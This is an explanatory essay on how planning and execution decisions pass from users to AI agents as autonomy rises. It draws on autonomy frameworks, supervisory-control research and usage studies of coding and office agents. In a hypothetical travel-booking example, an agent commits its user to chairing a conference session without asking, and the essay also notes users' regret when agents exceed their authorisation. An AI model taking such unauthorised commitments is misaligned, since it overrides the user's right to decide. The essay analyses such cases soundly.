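# How the division of labour between users and AI agents changes with autonomy

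## What passes from the user to the agent as autonomy grows?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or buying things. A chatbot answers a question and leaves the user to act on it, whereas an agent takes a request, works out the steps, carries them out and returns a result, which can take seconds or hours. Software engineers were the first to use agents in large numbers, which is why much of what researchers know about working with agents comes from programming.

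When an agent works longer without help, its user does less of the work and more of the directing, checking and correcting. Some decisions move to the agent along with the work. Users can easily miss this, because a request in ordinary language leaves most of the details open. Someone who asks an agent to fix a piece of code usually hasn't said which files it may change or how thorough the repair should be. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study based on 163,487 Reddit posts about agents, that the agent has to fill such gaps at every stage, from interpreting the request and planning to choosing its actions and deciding what to tell the user about them.

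### Autonomy, capability and authority

An agent's autonomy is how much it decides and does without the user's involvement, and its capability is how much it can do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish both from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent that has a web browser and a code editor but must ask for feedback before it continues has more agency and less autonomy.

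Decision authority is the right to settle a question within a task, whoever carries out the work. When an assistant buys the ticket that a manager picked, the manager has made the decision. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) take the same idea from office life in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil. An employee may be able to do a job alone and still need someone's approval first. People seem to care about authority independently of results. Mittal and colleagues cite work by Pochampally and colleagues, who found that users often felt regret when an agent went beyond what they had meant to authorise, even when the task counted as a success.

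*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of how people use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, separates planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). In the sessions Anthropic examined, users made most of the planning decisions and the agent made most of the execution decisions. Where the line falls between the two depends on the user. The choice of a connecting airport may be a detail to one traveller but determine whether the trip is possible for another who needs a visa to change planes there.

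Supervision is everything a user does to direct, watch, check and correct the agent's work, and a lot depends on when the user does it:

- **Approving beforehand.** The agent stops before a particular action and waits for a yes. This can prevent a mistake outright, provided the user reads the request and understands it. The price is that the user has to be there, and the work stands still until they answer.
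- **Watching with the power to stop.** The agent carries on while the user looks at what it is doing and interrupts if something seems wrong. This works only if the user is looking at the right moment and the action is slow enough to catch.
- **Reviewing afterwards.** The user inspects the finished work. This interrupts nobody, but on its own it is a poor safeguard against actions that nobody can undo.

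*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether someone can undo an action does not depend on who allowed it. For example, a user's approval does not change whether an air fare is refundable.

Responsibility is the duty to answer for the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as including the transfer of both authority and responsibility. That definition is sensible between two people or two companies, but a user can give an agent authority without also transferring responsibility. For example, a user who lets an agent choose a hotel may still have to explain the bill. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), which examines what workers need from AI, cites earlier research on the accountability gaps that arise in such cases.

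### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define their levels of autonomy by what is left for the user to do. As autonomy rises, the user's role changes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer.

| User's role | Who plans | Who acts | What the user can still control | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | User | User, with help from the agent on request | Everything; the agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves | The agent's suggestions settle matters of preference |
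| Collaborator | Both | Both, often in parallel | The plan and the agent's work, including taking over at any point | Work goes astray when it changes hands |
| Consultant | Agent, with the user's feedback | Mostly the agent | Comments, requests for changes, pausing | The agent asks at the wrong time or about the wrong things |
| Approver | Agent | Agent | A yes or no to consequential actions, under conditions the user can set beforehand | The user approves without reading; the agent misjudges what is consequential |
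| Observer | Agent | Agent | An activity log and an emergency off-switch | Small errors build on each other |

The last column draws mostly on the open questions Feng and colleagues list for developers. They did not measure how often any of these things happen. They also sort products into the levels, as of June 2025: Microsoft Copilot makes the user an operator, Google's Gemini Deep Research makes the user a consultant, and the coding agent Devin makes the user an approver. These labels go out of date quickly, and changing a setting can also change the user's role within one product.

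Suppose a researcher in Manchester uses an agent to arrange a trip to a three-day conference in Lisbon, for which the university will pay up to £900. The agent has a web browser, a payment card, and access to the researcher's calendar and email. The model, tools and budget are the same at every level of autonomy, and only the researcher's role changes.

**As operator**, the researcher decides to fly out the evening before, opens an airline's site and asks the agent to compare three fares. The agent fills in the passenger form and mentions that one of the hotels is forty minutes from the venue. It buys nothing until the researcher presses the button. The agent can do little without the researcher's knowledge, but the researcher still does most of the work. The agent also has some influence over the choice, since listing one fare first makes the researcher more likely to pick it. Feng and colleagues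 want an agent at this level to stay out of decisions that depend on the user's preferences, so it has to be able to recognise those decisions.

**As collaborator**, the researcher gets a draft itinerary from the agent and edits it directly. The researcher books the hotel, because colleagues are staying nearby, and the agent books the flights. If the agent starts searching for flights from the wrong airport, the researcher can take over the browser and finish the booking. Problems arise when the two fail to coordinate. The researcher might move the arrival forward by a day in the shared itinerary while the agent is paying for a flight on the old date, or the itinerary might assign the airport transfer to neither of them, so nobody books it.

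**As consultant**, the researcher reviews a plan for the whole trip and answers questions, such as whether a 6 a.m. flight is acceptable or whether staying near the venue is worth £60 more. The researcher replies by message and can pause the agent or have it redo a step, but no longer changes the bookings by hand. The timing of questions matters a lot, because an agent that asks about the early flight only after booking the hotel may have to cancel the hotel as well. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent should handle a request that sets off other changes. They also suspect that an agent at this level needs a training period with its user before it asks good questions.

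**As approver**, the researcher sets one condition before the agent starts, which is that it must ask before paying. The agent chooses the flights and hotel, then asks the researcher to confirm a complete basket for £870. If the researcher were a consultant, the agent would have asked what they wanted before choosing. A researcher reading the request between two meetings may well see that the total is under budget, approve it, and notice the 6 a.m. departure only later. The condition also covers only what the researcher thought of in advance. While sorting out the registration, the agent might commit the researcher to chairing a session by accepting the organisers' invitation, without asking for approval because accepting costs nothing.

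**As observer**, the researcher writes "get me to the conference" and reads the confirmations in a log. If the agent mistakes the date of a pre-conference workshop for the opening day, the flights, hotel and calendar entries will all be based on that error. The researcher can hit the off-switch after seeing the first wrong booking, but this stops the agent without undoing what it has done, leaving the researcher with a non-refundable ticket and a partly booked trip. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a place for it in sealed test environments and in work so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse.

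The agent takes over the work of planning fairly early, while the researcher keeps a say in the plan. The researcher loses that say on becoming an approver, who can see the plan but approves or rejects only particular actions. The power to reject individual actions is the last one the researcher loses.

### Older scales, and an agent that may not spend money

Engineers were grading this sort of arrangement long before there were AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, including by supervisory control, in which a person oversees a machine that does part of the job by itself. Their scale has ten levels. In the shortened form that most later writers use, it runs like this:

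1. The human makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the human.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only if asked.
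9. The computer acts and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

Some of these arrangements have no clear place among the five user roles. An agent that writes "I will buy the 10:40 flight in fifteen minutes unless you object" is at level six, where silence counts as consent. The researcher is not quite an approver, since the agent doesn't wait for an answer, and not quite an observer. Levels seven to nine differ only in what the human finds out. This is also a transfer to the agent, because a user who learns about a booking only when the agent chooses to mention it has little chance to correct it.

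A single scale gives a whole system one level of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), kept the idea of levels but applied it separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A system can then be highly automated in one function and barely automated in another.

Suppose the researcher's agent can plan the Lisbon trip freely but is forbidden to spend money. The arrangement's place on the ladder of user roles depends on how the ban works. If the agent prepares the payment and waits for approval, the researcher is an approver, and the ladder describes the arrangement well. If the agent has no card, settles the whole itinerary without consulting anyone, and leaves the researcher to pay by hand, the researcher is an operator for payments and close to an observer for everything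 else. A single number for the whole arrangement will then either understate the agent's power over the plan or overstate its power over the money.

Describing the agent by the four functions works better. It gathers and analyses information with full automation, decides with a high level of automation, and pays with almost none. But "acting" is too broad a category, because the same agent may be free to email the hotel, hold a room without charge and accept the invitation to chair a session. A description that users could rely on needs a separate level for each kind of action, and often for each amount of money.

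Some recent frameworks make a similar distinction. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* keeps five levels of autonomy, adapted from Feng and colleagues, and adds a separate scale of agency for how far the agent's available actions reach. Taking the card away reduces the agent's agency, while making it ask before using the card reduces its autonomy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy separately from permission to take part in an action. Its level A1 fits the researcher's ban on spending fairly well. At that level the agent may analyse and make proposals, which can be subject to a value limit, but it cannot itself cause a consequential effect.

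The same level number can mean different things in different schemes, so a buyer learns very little from the label "level 3 agent" until the seller names the scheme. An A3 agent in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* acts alone within set bounds, while in Zheng and colleagues' scheme it acts under human supervision. At level 3 in Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user is a consultant.

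A profile with a separate level for each function makes the functions look more independent than they are. By the time the researcher reaches the payment page, the agent has fixed the dates, chosen a hotel and found a fare that expires in twenty minutes. Only the researcher can spend money, but in practice they must either pay for this trip or start again. By planning the trip, the agent has gained a good deal of authority over the spending, though no setting gave it any.

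Jamieson and Skraaning, who specialise in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), also question how well models based on levels of automation predict anything. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they doubt that such models offer useful input to the design and operation of highly automated systems. They were writing about complex workplaces in general, not AI agents, but the same doubt applies to the newer levels for agents, since Feng and colleagues offer no measurements linking their levels to mistakes caught or harm avoided. Their five roles are a good vocabulary for describing who may do what, but they are not safety ratings.

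### Is autonomy a design choice?

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, contrasts two views of where an agent's autonomy comes from. Morris and colleagues suggested in 2023 that higher levels of autonomy arrive as AI becomes more capable. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy can be a deliberate decision by the developer. The developer can choose how much the agent involves its user even when the model, tools and environment stay the same.

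The Lisbon trip supports them up to a point, because the same agent could book it in five different ways. They also get some support from the fact that some of an agent's autonomy is visible in its code. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon and colleagues propose scoring autonomy by reading the orchestration code, the program that runs the agent, without running the agent on a task. If that works even roughly, a developer wrote part of the agent's autonomy into its code. Feng and colleagues consider this a useful first check but note that it misses how the agent and its user interact.

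Zheng and colleagues rate what a system can do and what it may do on separate five-level scales. In two of their cases, a working company keeps the system one level below what it could do. The first system finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. It can run the whole repair from a single request, but a human supervisor approves the consequential steps because a badly judged repair can corrupt other data downstream. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company lets it only advise, partly because nobody can reverse a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well.

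These are two systems at one firm, described by people who designed the framework, with no comparison of results at different levels of autonomy. They do show that a company can limit a capable system's autonomy and still find it worth running, and that autonomy is independent of capability mainly when it is set lower than capability would allow. In the ExxonMobil scheme, capability sets the highest level of autonomy a system may have, and the company can choose any level below that. A developer can always have a strong agent ask more questions, but having a weak agent ask fewer will not make it better at the job. Feng and colleagues observe, however, that a weak agent can manage alone if the task is simple and well defined.

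Feng and colleagues' proposed measure of autonomy again depends on capability. In their "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen pass mark, it counts as an observer-level agent. If it fails, a user helps with approvals and rejections, then with consultation, and so on until the agent passes. The kind of help it needed determines its level. If the pass mark is 80%, an agent that scores 65% alone, 72% with approvals and 84% with consultation is at the consultant level. Suppose the developer then swaps in a better model, changes nothing else, and the agent scores 83% alone. It moves up two levels, although the product may still put the same questions to its user. The procedure measures how little help the agent needs, which is a matter of capability. Counting how often the agent involves its user, whether or not it needs to, would be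 closer to their own definition.

A more practical objection is that even if developers set a low level of autonomy, it may not stay low, because users of a capable agent will get tired of its questions and switch them off. There is some evidence for this. By default, Claude Code shows a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow a particular action, before it acts. Users can skip these prompts by turning on auto-approve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

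Users do loosen limits with experience, but it is less clear whether greater model capability is the cause. Anthropic also tracked the longest turns, a turn being the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45. If better models alone had led users to let agents work longer, it should have jumped with each release. Anthropic suggests growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements as other causes. The figures on auto-approve also need care, because people who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and some may have wanted fewer prompts from the start. Switching off the prompts doesn't mean that users stop supervising, since experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. All of this evidence comes from the seller of one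 product, which people use overwhelmingly for software, where the agent's work is comparatively easy to test.

The objection does weaken a strong version of the claim, in which the developer picks a level of autonomy and the agent stays at it. Anthropic describes the autonomy that agents exercise as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The model may stop and ask when it could have continued. The user may turn off the prompts, and the product's designers decide whether that is possible. Autonomy is still a matter of choice on this account, but several parties are choosing, and the developer also chooses how much the others can decide.

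The five roles also leave out the organisation the user works for. *From Tool to Agent* observes that work on agent autonomy mostly concerns the agent and its immediate user, and sets out to study agents inside organisations. The £900 limit on the Lisbon trip belongs to the university. The researcher can switch off every prompt, but cannot give the agent authority to spend £1,200 because the researcher never had that authority. If the university wants its limit to hold regardless of the researcher's settings, it has to put the limit somewhere the researcher cannot change it, such as on the card itself. Zheng and colleagues likewise leave the level of autonomy to the organisation, which they expect to raise it as confidence in the system grows and lower it if conditions change. In their account, limits loosen only after someone has weighed the risk, whereas a Claude Code user can simply turn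 on auto-approve.

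## Who makes which decisions in practice?

The companies that sell agents hold most of the records of how people use them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity have all published large studies of those records, but only Anthropic's study counts decisions. The other two measure how much work users hand over and how long the agent spends on it. These amounts often change along with who makes the decisions, but they don't measure it directly.

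### Counting decisions in Claude Code

Anthropic's June 2026 study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 list the meaningful decisions in each transcript instead of reading the transcripts themselves. The model labelled each decision as planning or execution and credited it to the user or the agent. Each session therefore has two scores, the user's share of planning decisions and the user's share of execution decisions.

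For example, the treasurer of a choir might ask Claude Code to add a page to the choir's website for exporting a list of unpaid subscriptions. The treasurer wants current members only, and will consider the job finished when the file opens in Excel. The agent decides to include everyone's phone number. The treasurer has made three of the four planning decisions, so the session scores 75% for planning. The agent then chooses which file to edit, how to query the database, which spreadsheet library to use and which test to run, and the treasurer tells it to reuse the login check from another page. The treasurer has made one of these five execution decisions, so the session scores 20% for execution.

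The averages for the real sessions are close to that. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions.

However, these shares weight every decision equally. The decision about phone numbers may be the only one about the choir's new page that anyone regrets, but it counts the same as the choice of spreadsheet library. The labels also don't allow for joint decisions. If the agent suggests leaving out members on a break and the treasurer answers "fine", the model has to attribute the decision to one of them.

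Anthropic checked some of the model's other labels against automatic logs, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did show code changes. But the logs don't record whose idea a change was. A stronger model agreed with Anthropic's classifiers on most sessions, though two models can share a mistake, and Anthropic warns that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to provide a definitive check. The figures of 70% and 20% are therefore approximate, but moderate labelling errors would not close the gap between them.

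The study also counts what the agent does between messages. A typical session has about four turns. In each turn, the agent takes about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and writes about 2,400 words. It took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made over 80% of the planning decisions. Handing over the plan may not itself make turns longer, because people may do so mainly on large, open-ended jobs that need many actions anyway. Turns are also longer when the user knows the subject well.

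In about 2% of sessions the agent took more than 100 actions per message, far above the average, and in about one in 2,300 it took more than 500. Users who send one message for every 500 actions can have decided very few of the details, unless they specified them all at the start.

All of these sessions were interactive. Anthropic excluded use through software development kits and other companies' code editors, as well as "headless" runs, in which someone starts Claude Code with a single prompt and has no further conversation with it. Much of the excluded use is automated, and Anthropic acknowledges that non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity. No user is present to make decisions during a headless run, so the 70% figure probably overstates users' share of planning across all of Claude Code's work.

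*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding-agent sessions that Baumann and colleagues gathered from open-source developers, provides a partial check from outside the companies. It sorts sessions by the user's behaviour. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who sticks to one goal and meticulously corrects the agent's output. Nitpickers were the most common type even in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent writes nearly all the code, accounting for 36.7% of them. Other users made vague requests and left the decisions to the agent, or changed their goals partway through.

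The nitpickers are consistent with Anthropic's finding that users keep control of the goal. They also show that users who make few execution decisions may still care about execution, because many nitpickers let the agent choose first and then overrule the choices they dislike.

### Running time and human involvement

Anthropic's February 2026 study used data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build their own agents on its models. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a piece of work from start to finish, but only within that one product. The API data covers thousands of different customers, but Anthropic can't reliably join their separate requests into sessions. The researchers therefore took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email) from the API and analysed each one in isolation.

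Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, including those the user cut short. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was just as stable. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat after mid-January 2026. Anthropic suggests that it fell because a rush of new users changed the mix of sessions and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work.

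Running time is a rough measure of an agent's autonomy. A faster model, or an agent that divides a job among several helpers, can finish the same work sooner without any more involvement from the user. An agent can also spend half an hour waiting for a slow test without making any decisions.

For the API sample, the researchers had Claude judge how complex each task was and whether a person was involved. A person was involved in 87% of the tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of the calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic offers two explanations for the difference. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give the agent more freedom.

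Both percentages could be too high or too low. When the researchers checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. Anthropic therefore treats the figures as upper bounds. But Anthropic cannot see whether a customer's staff review the finished work in their own systems. The sample also consists of calls, not tasks, so an agent that makes 500 calls on one job counts 500 times as much as an agent that makes one. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering.

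### How much work people hand over at once

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and, increasingly, other office work. They used a small model, gpt-5-mini, to estimate how much hands-on work each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of active individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take more than an hour rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests estimated to take more than eight hours, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

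These figures are shares of users, and someone who sends more requests has more chances to send a large one. If each request has the same independent chance p of passing a threshold, a user who sends n requests passes it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Under this model, users sending about 2.8 times as many requests of the same kind could account for the whole rise in the one-hour figure, but they would have to send about fourteen times as many to account for the rise in the eight-hour figure. Real users differ, so this is only a rough test, but it suggests that the eight-hour figure is the better evidence that people have started to hand over larger jobs.

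The time estimates are rough too. Johnston and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and found a correlation of 0.65 between the estimates and the average time of the five fastest solvers. These problems are short and self-contained, unlike a day of ordinary work. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, compared a similar method with 34 human estimates for real coding sessions. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, with some larger misses. An error of that size can mean estimating eight hours for a three-hour job. The trend is less affected if the model errs in the same direction every month. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the thresholds as directional rather than exact,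 and notes that they come from a random 0.1% sample of individual users.

A large request doesn't have to transfer many decisions to the agent. A user can ask for a week's work in one sentence or in a ten-page specification, and the estimated human work time may be the same for both. Users were more than twice as likely to ask for over an hour of human work in the first turn of a Codex conversation as in the fourth. They seem to hand over most of a job at the start and then send narrower refinements.

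Johnston and colleagues estimated the size of requests only for people with individual accounts. For organisations and for OpenAI's own workers, they measured how heavily people use Codex. Their figures for June 2026 show very large differences:

| | Individual accounts | Organisational accounts | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users of ChatGPT or Codex who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
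| Codex's share of output tokens from the two products | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who used at least one skill in a week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Skills are reusable instructions for a particular kind of work, such as a team's rules for drawing charts. Someone who writes a skill decides in advance how the agent should do that work. The agent may then seem to be making decisions during a session that a person made weeks earlier.

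The median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. At the 99th percentile, the daily total was about 71 hours, which is possible only because these employees run several agents at once. OpenAI employees have no limits on their AI use, receive training, and know the models unusually well. Johnston and colleagues treat them as an indication of how use may develop and do not claim that they are typical.

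Customers also differ a lot in how much they use AI. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that the heaviest-using 10% of firms produce 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* defines typical firms as the middle 10%. None of these figures show whether the heavy users also leave more of the planning to the agent, since a firm could produce many tokens by having agents carry out very detailed instructions.

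### Agents outside programming

The best evidence on general office work comes from Perplexity, which sells an AI search product, Search, and an agent, Computer. People use Computer mostly for research and for producing documents and other finished work. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares sessions in which the same person gave each product an almost identical request. This makes the comparison fairer, because people normally give the agent harder jobs. Computer worked autonomously for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search.

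After the first request, people using Computer were also more likely than those using Search to ask it to check or extend the work. Search users had to break the task into steps and carry out many of them by hand. The division of labour with Computer resembles the one in Claude Code, where the user sets the direction and the agent handles the steps, but Yang and colleagues did not count decisions. Figures comparable to the 70% and 20% still do not exist for agents outside programming.

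In a summary also titled *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang reports that Computer paused for the user in 38% of sessions, mostly for approval or clarification. Users stopped it in only 3.7% of sessions, about the same as for Search (3.4%). Yang takes this as a sign that users largely trust the agent to run to completion, but the data don't show whether users trusted the agent or were just not watching it. The study also covers only the product's first three months, when many of the users were enthusiasts, and only requests that people had thought worth trying in Search as well.

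### Could agents handle more autonomy than they get?

Anthropic concluded in February that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It based this partly on the smooth growth in the longest turns across model releases. It also compared turn length with an outside estimate from METR, which found that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile for turns in Claude Code was about 42 minutes.

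METR's five hours is how long the task takes a person, while the 42 minutes is how long the agent runs. As Anthropic itself points out, these are different quantities, so subtracting one from the other isn't meaningful. The two can be far apart, as in Perplexity's figures. Yang and colleagues estimated that a person with Search would need 269 minutes for the matched tasks, on which Computer worked for 26 minutes. Computer did the whole task faster than a person would, so the gap doesn't mean it was using only a tenth of its ability.

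METR also tests agents without human help or real consequences, and a 50% success rate is a poor reason to leave an agent alone with something important. If an agent fails half the time on longer jobs, a user who stops it after ten minutes to check its work may be using it well.

A fairer comparison would measure both sides in human working time. The Codex study comes closest. In May 2026, about a quarter of its individual users sent at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. But the study does not report how often Codex completed such requests or how much help it needed.

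Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is encouraging, but improved models could produce the same pattern even if people had never intervened more than they needed to, because a better agent needs less help. To test whether people had been intervening too much, Anthropic would have to give users the same model and similar tasks, ask some of them at random to intervene less, and compare the finished work, which none of these usage studies did.

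The differences between groups of Codex users are better evidence that many customers could get more out of agents than they currently do. Johnston and colleagues argue that if capability alone determined use, people with access to the same model would use it in similar ways, but they don't. Training, access to the right files and a firm's procedures for reviewing work all seem to matter. Getting more out of agents could still mean handing over more work without handing over more authority.

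People can leave an agent to run for hours and still control its plan. In *Atlas* (2026), a study of how people make sense of long agent runs, 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents daily or almost daily described runs lasting from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. One kept the research goals and analysis preferences in a file and told the agent to consult it at every review.

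More recent figures from Anthropic suggest that users' attention has become the main constraint there. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input.

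The time agents spend waiting could count as overhang, since they might be working instead. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent that waits an hour to learn which of two products its user wants loses that hour, but it may have no other way to find out. Users make most of the planning decisions partly because they know what they want. A more capable agent can guess better, but the choice may still belong to the user.

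When carrying out tasks, agents probably often stop, or users stop them, before they reach the limit of what they can do. There is much weaker evidence that users should give up more of the planning. AI companies also have an interest in whether users delegate more, because they earn more when people use agents more. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold the usage data and that their published analyses often answer the labs' own questions. In a pilot that year, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies, but it still collected the data for them.

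According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another default. In auto mode an automated check, not the user, allows or blocks each action. Before this change, a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission prompts switched off altogether. The decision shares and turn lengths in the February and June studies predate the change. If turns have grown longer since August, that is weak evidence that users trust agents more, because many users will never have changed the setting.

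## What work does supervising agents involve?

Supervising an agent has a lot in common with the supervisory control of aircraft, power plants and underwater vehicles, which engineers analysed decades ago. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe a cycle of five stages. An operator in charge of a heated mixing tank at a paint factory might go through them like this:

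1. Plan: the operator decides that the next batch needs two hours at 60°C.
2. Teach: the operator enters the time and temperature into the controller. (Sheridan and Hennessy call this stage "instructing".)
3. Monitor: the operator watches the readings and makes small adjustments while the controller carries on.
4. Intervene: a valve sticks, so the operator switches off the automatic heating and takes over.
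5. Learn: the operator works out that this paint heats faster than expected, and plans the next batch differently.

The stages form loops of different lengths. The shortest is within monitoring, where the operator watches, adjusts and watches again. A longer one runs from intervening back to teaching, because the operator has to give the controller new instructions before it can restart. The longest runs from learning back to planning, and links what the operator learns from one batch to the plan for the next.

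### Seven stages for a coding agent

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, examined how well these stages fit AI agents. They watched 19 experienced developers use their usual agents for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects, then asked each developer to draw a diagram of how they supervise. The researchers settled on seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets.

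An example shows how these fit together. A developer who maintains a public library's website wants it to email members two days before a loan is due.

The developer starts by writing a plan that describes the current system, limits each member to one reminder a day, and bars the agent from changing the code that calculates fines. The developer asks the agent to criticise the draft, and the agent asks what should happen when someone has several books due. The developer adds that one email should list them all. They can repeat this process several times before the agent starts work.

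Once the agent starts, the developer monitors it for a few minutes, sees it open the right files, and then stops watching to plan another task. Park and colleagues call this second activity waiting, and developers often switch between monitoring and waiting. If the agent had begun to rebuild the loans database, the developer would have stopped it and gone back to the plan.

When the agent finishes, the developer reviews the work. The tests pass, but a trial run shows that members also get reminders about e-books, which are returned automatically. The plan didn't mention e-books. The developer teaches the agent by telling it to leave them out. In the next review, the only problem is the subject line, "Loan expiry notification". Rewriting it takes less time than asking the agent to, so the developer makes a manual fix and checks the email once more.

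Finally, the developer updates the project's assets, the lasting resources that guide agents in later tasks. Here, the developer adds a line about e-books to an instruction file that the agent reads at the start of each session. This stage is optional, and many tasks end without it.

Two of the changes to Sheridan's cycle need explaining. First, planning now includes the initial teaching. The paint factory's operator has to translate the plan into settings because the controller cannot read it, but an agent can read the plan directly. One of Park and colleagues' participants said that "the planning itself was the teaching". The separate teaching stage is then only for corrections. This saves a step but removes a check on whether the plan is complete. A controller with no temperature setting will not heat the tank, whereas an agent given an incomplete plan will usually guess what is missing.

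The second change is that review becomes a separate stage. Sheridan's framework treats assessing the result as part of monitoring, which makes sense when a thermometer shows the batch's condition throughout. But an agent's work often can't be judged until it is finished, and the developer may not have been watching. One participant said they sometimes watched YouTube while the agent worked. Even a developer who reads every command may not notice the e-book problem until an email arrives and shows that what they wrote differs from what they wanted.

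The new framework may resemble the old one partly because Park and colleagues explained Sheridan's stages to the developers before asking them for the diagrams. The differences are therefore more convincing than the similarities, since the developers added waiting and review, which Sheridan's model lacked. The tasks were also short, and people probably monitor their agents more carefully when a researcher is observing.

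Park and colleagues then applied the framework to 102 Reddit threads about coding agents. The first 30 threads they analysed contained 1,114 relevant passages, including 366 about review, 204 about planning, 73 about monitoring and 40 about manual fixes. These counts measure what developers discuss, which may differ from how they spend their time.

### Supervision before, during and after the work

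For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. They found four forms of what they call oversight work, which correspond roughly to the stages above.

| When | Sheridan and Hennessy | Park and colleagues | Dhanorkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between tasks | Learn | Update assets | A priori control: settings, standing instructions, lists of forbidden actions |
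| Before the agent starts | Plan, teach | Plan | Co-planning: drafting the plan with the agent, dividing up the task |
| While it works | Monitor, intervene | Monitor, wait | Real-time monitoring: reading logs, pausing or stopping the agent |
| After it finishes | Part of monitoring | Review, teach, manual fix | Post hoc review: inspecting, testing and correcting the result |

Both recent studies found that much of the work happens before the agent does anything. Some of the interviewed developers spent a lot of time on settings and instructions, while others used the defaults. In co-planning, developers divided large tasks into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the most important few lines of code themselves to show the agent what they meant. They found it hard to know how much to explain. One developer felt silly telling an agent to use Python when that seemed obvious,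 but agents went wrong when developers left out things any colleague would have known.

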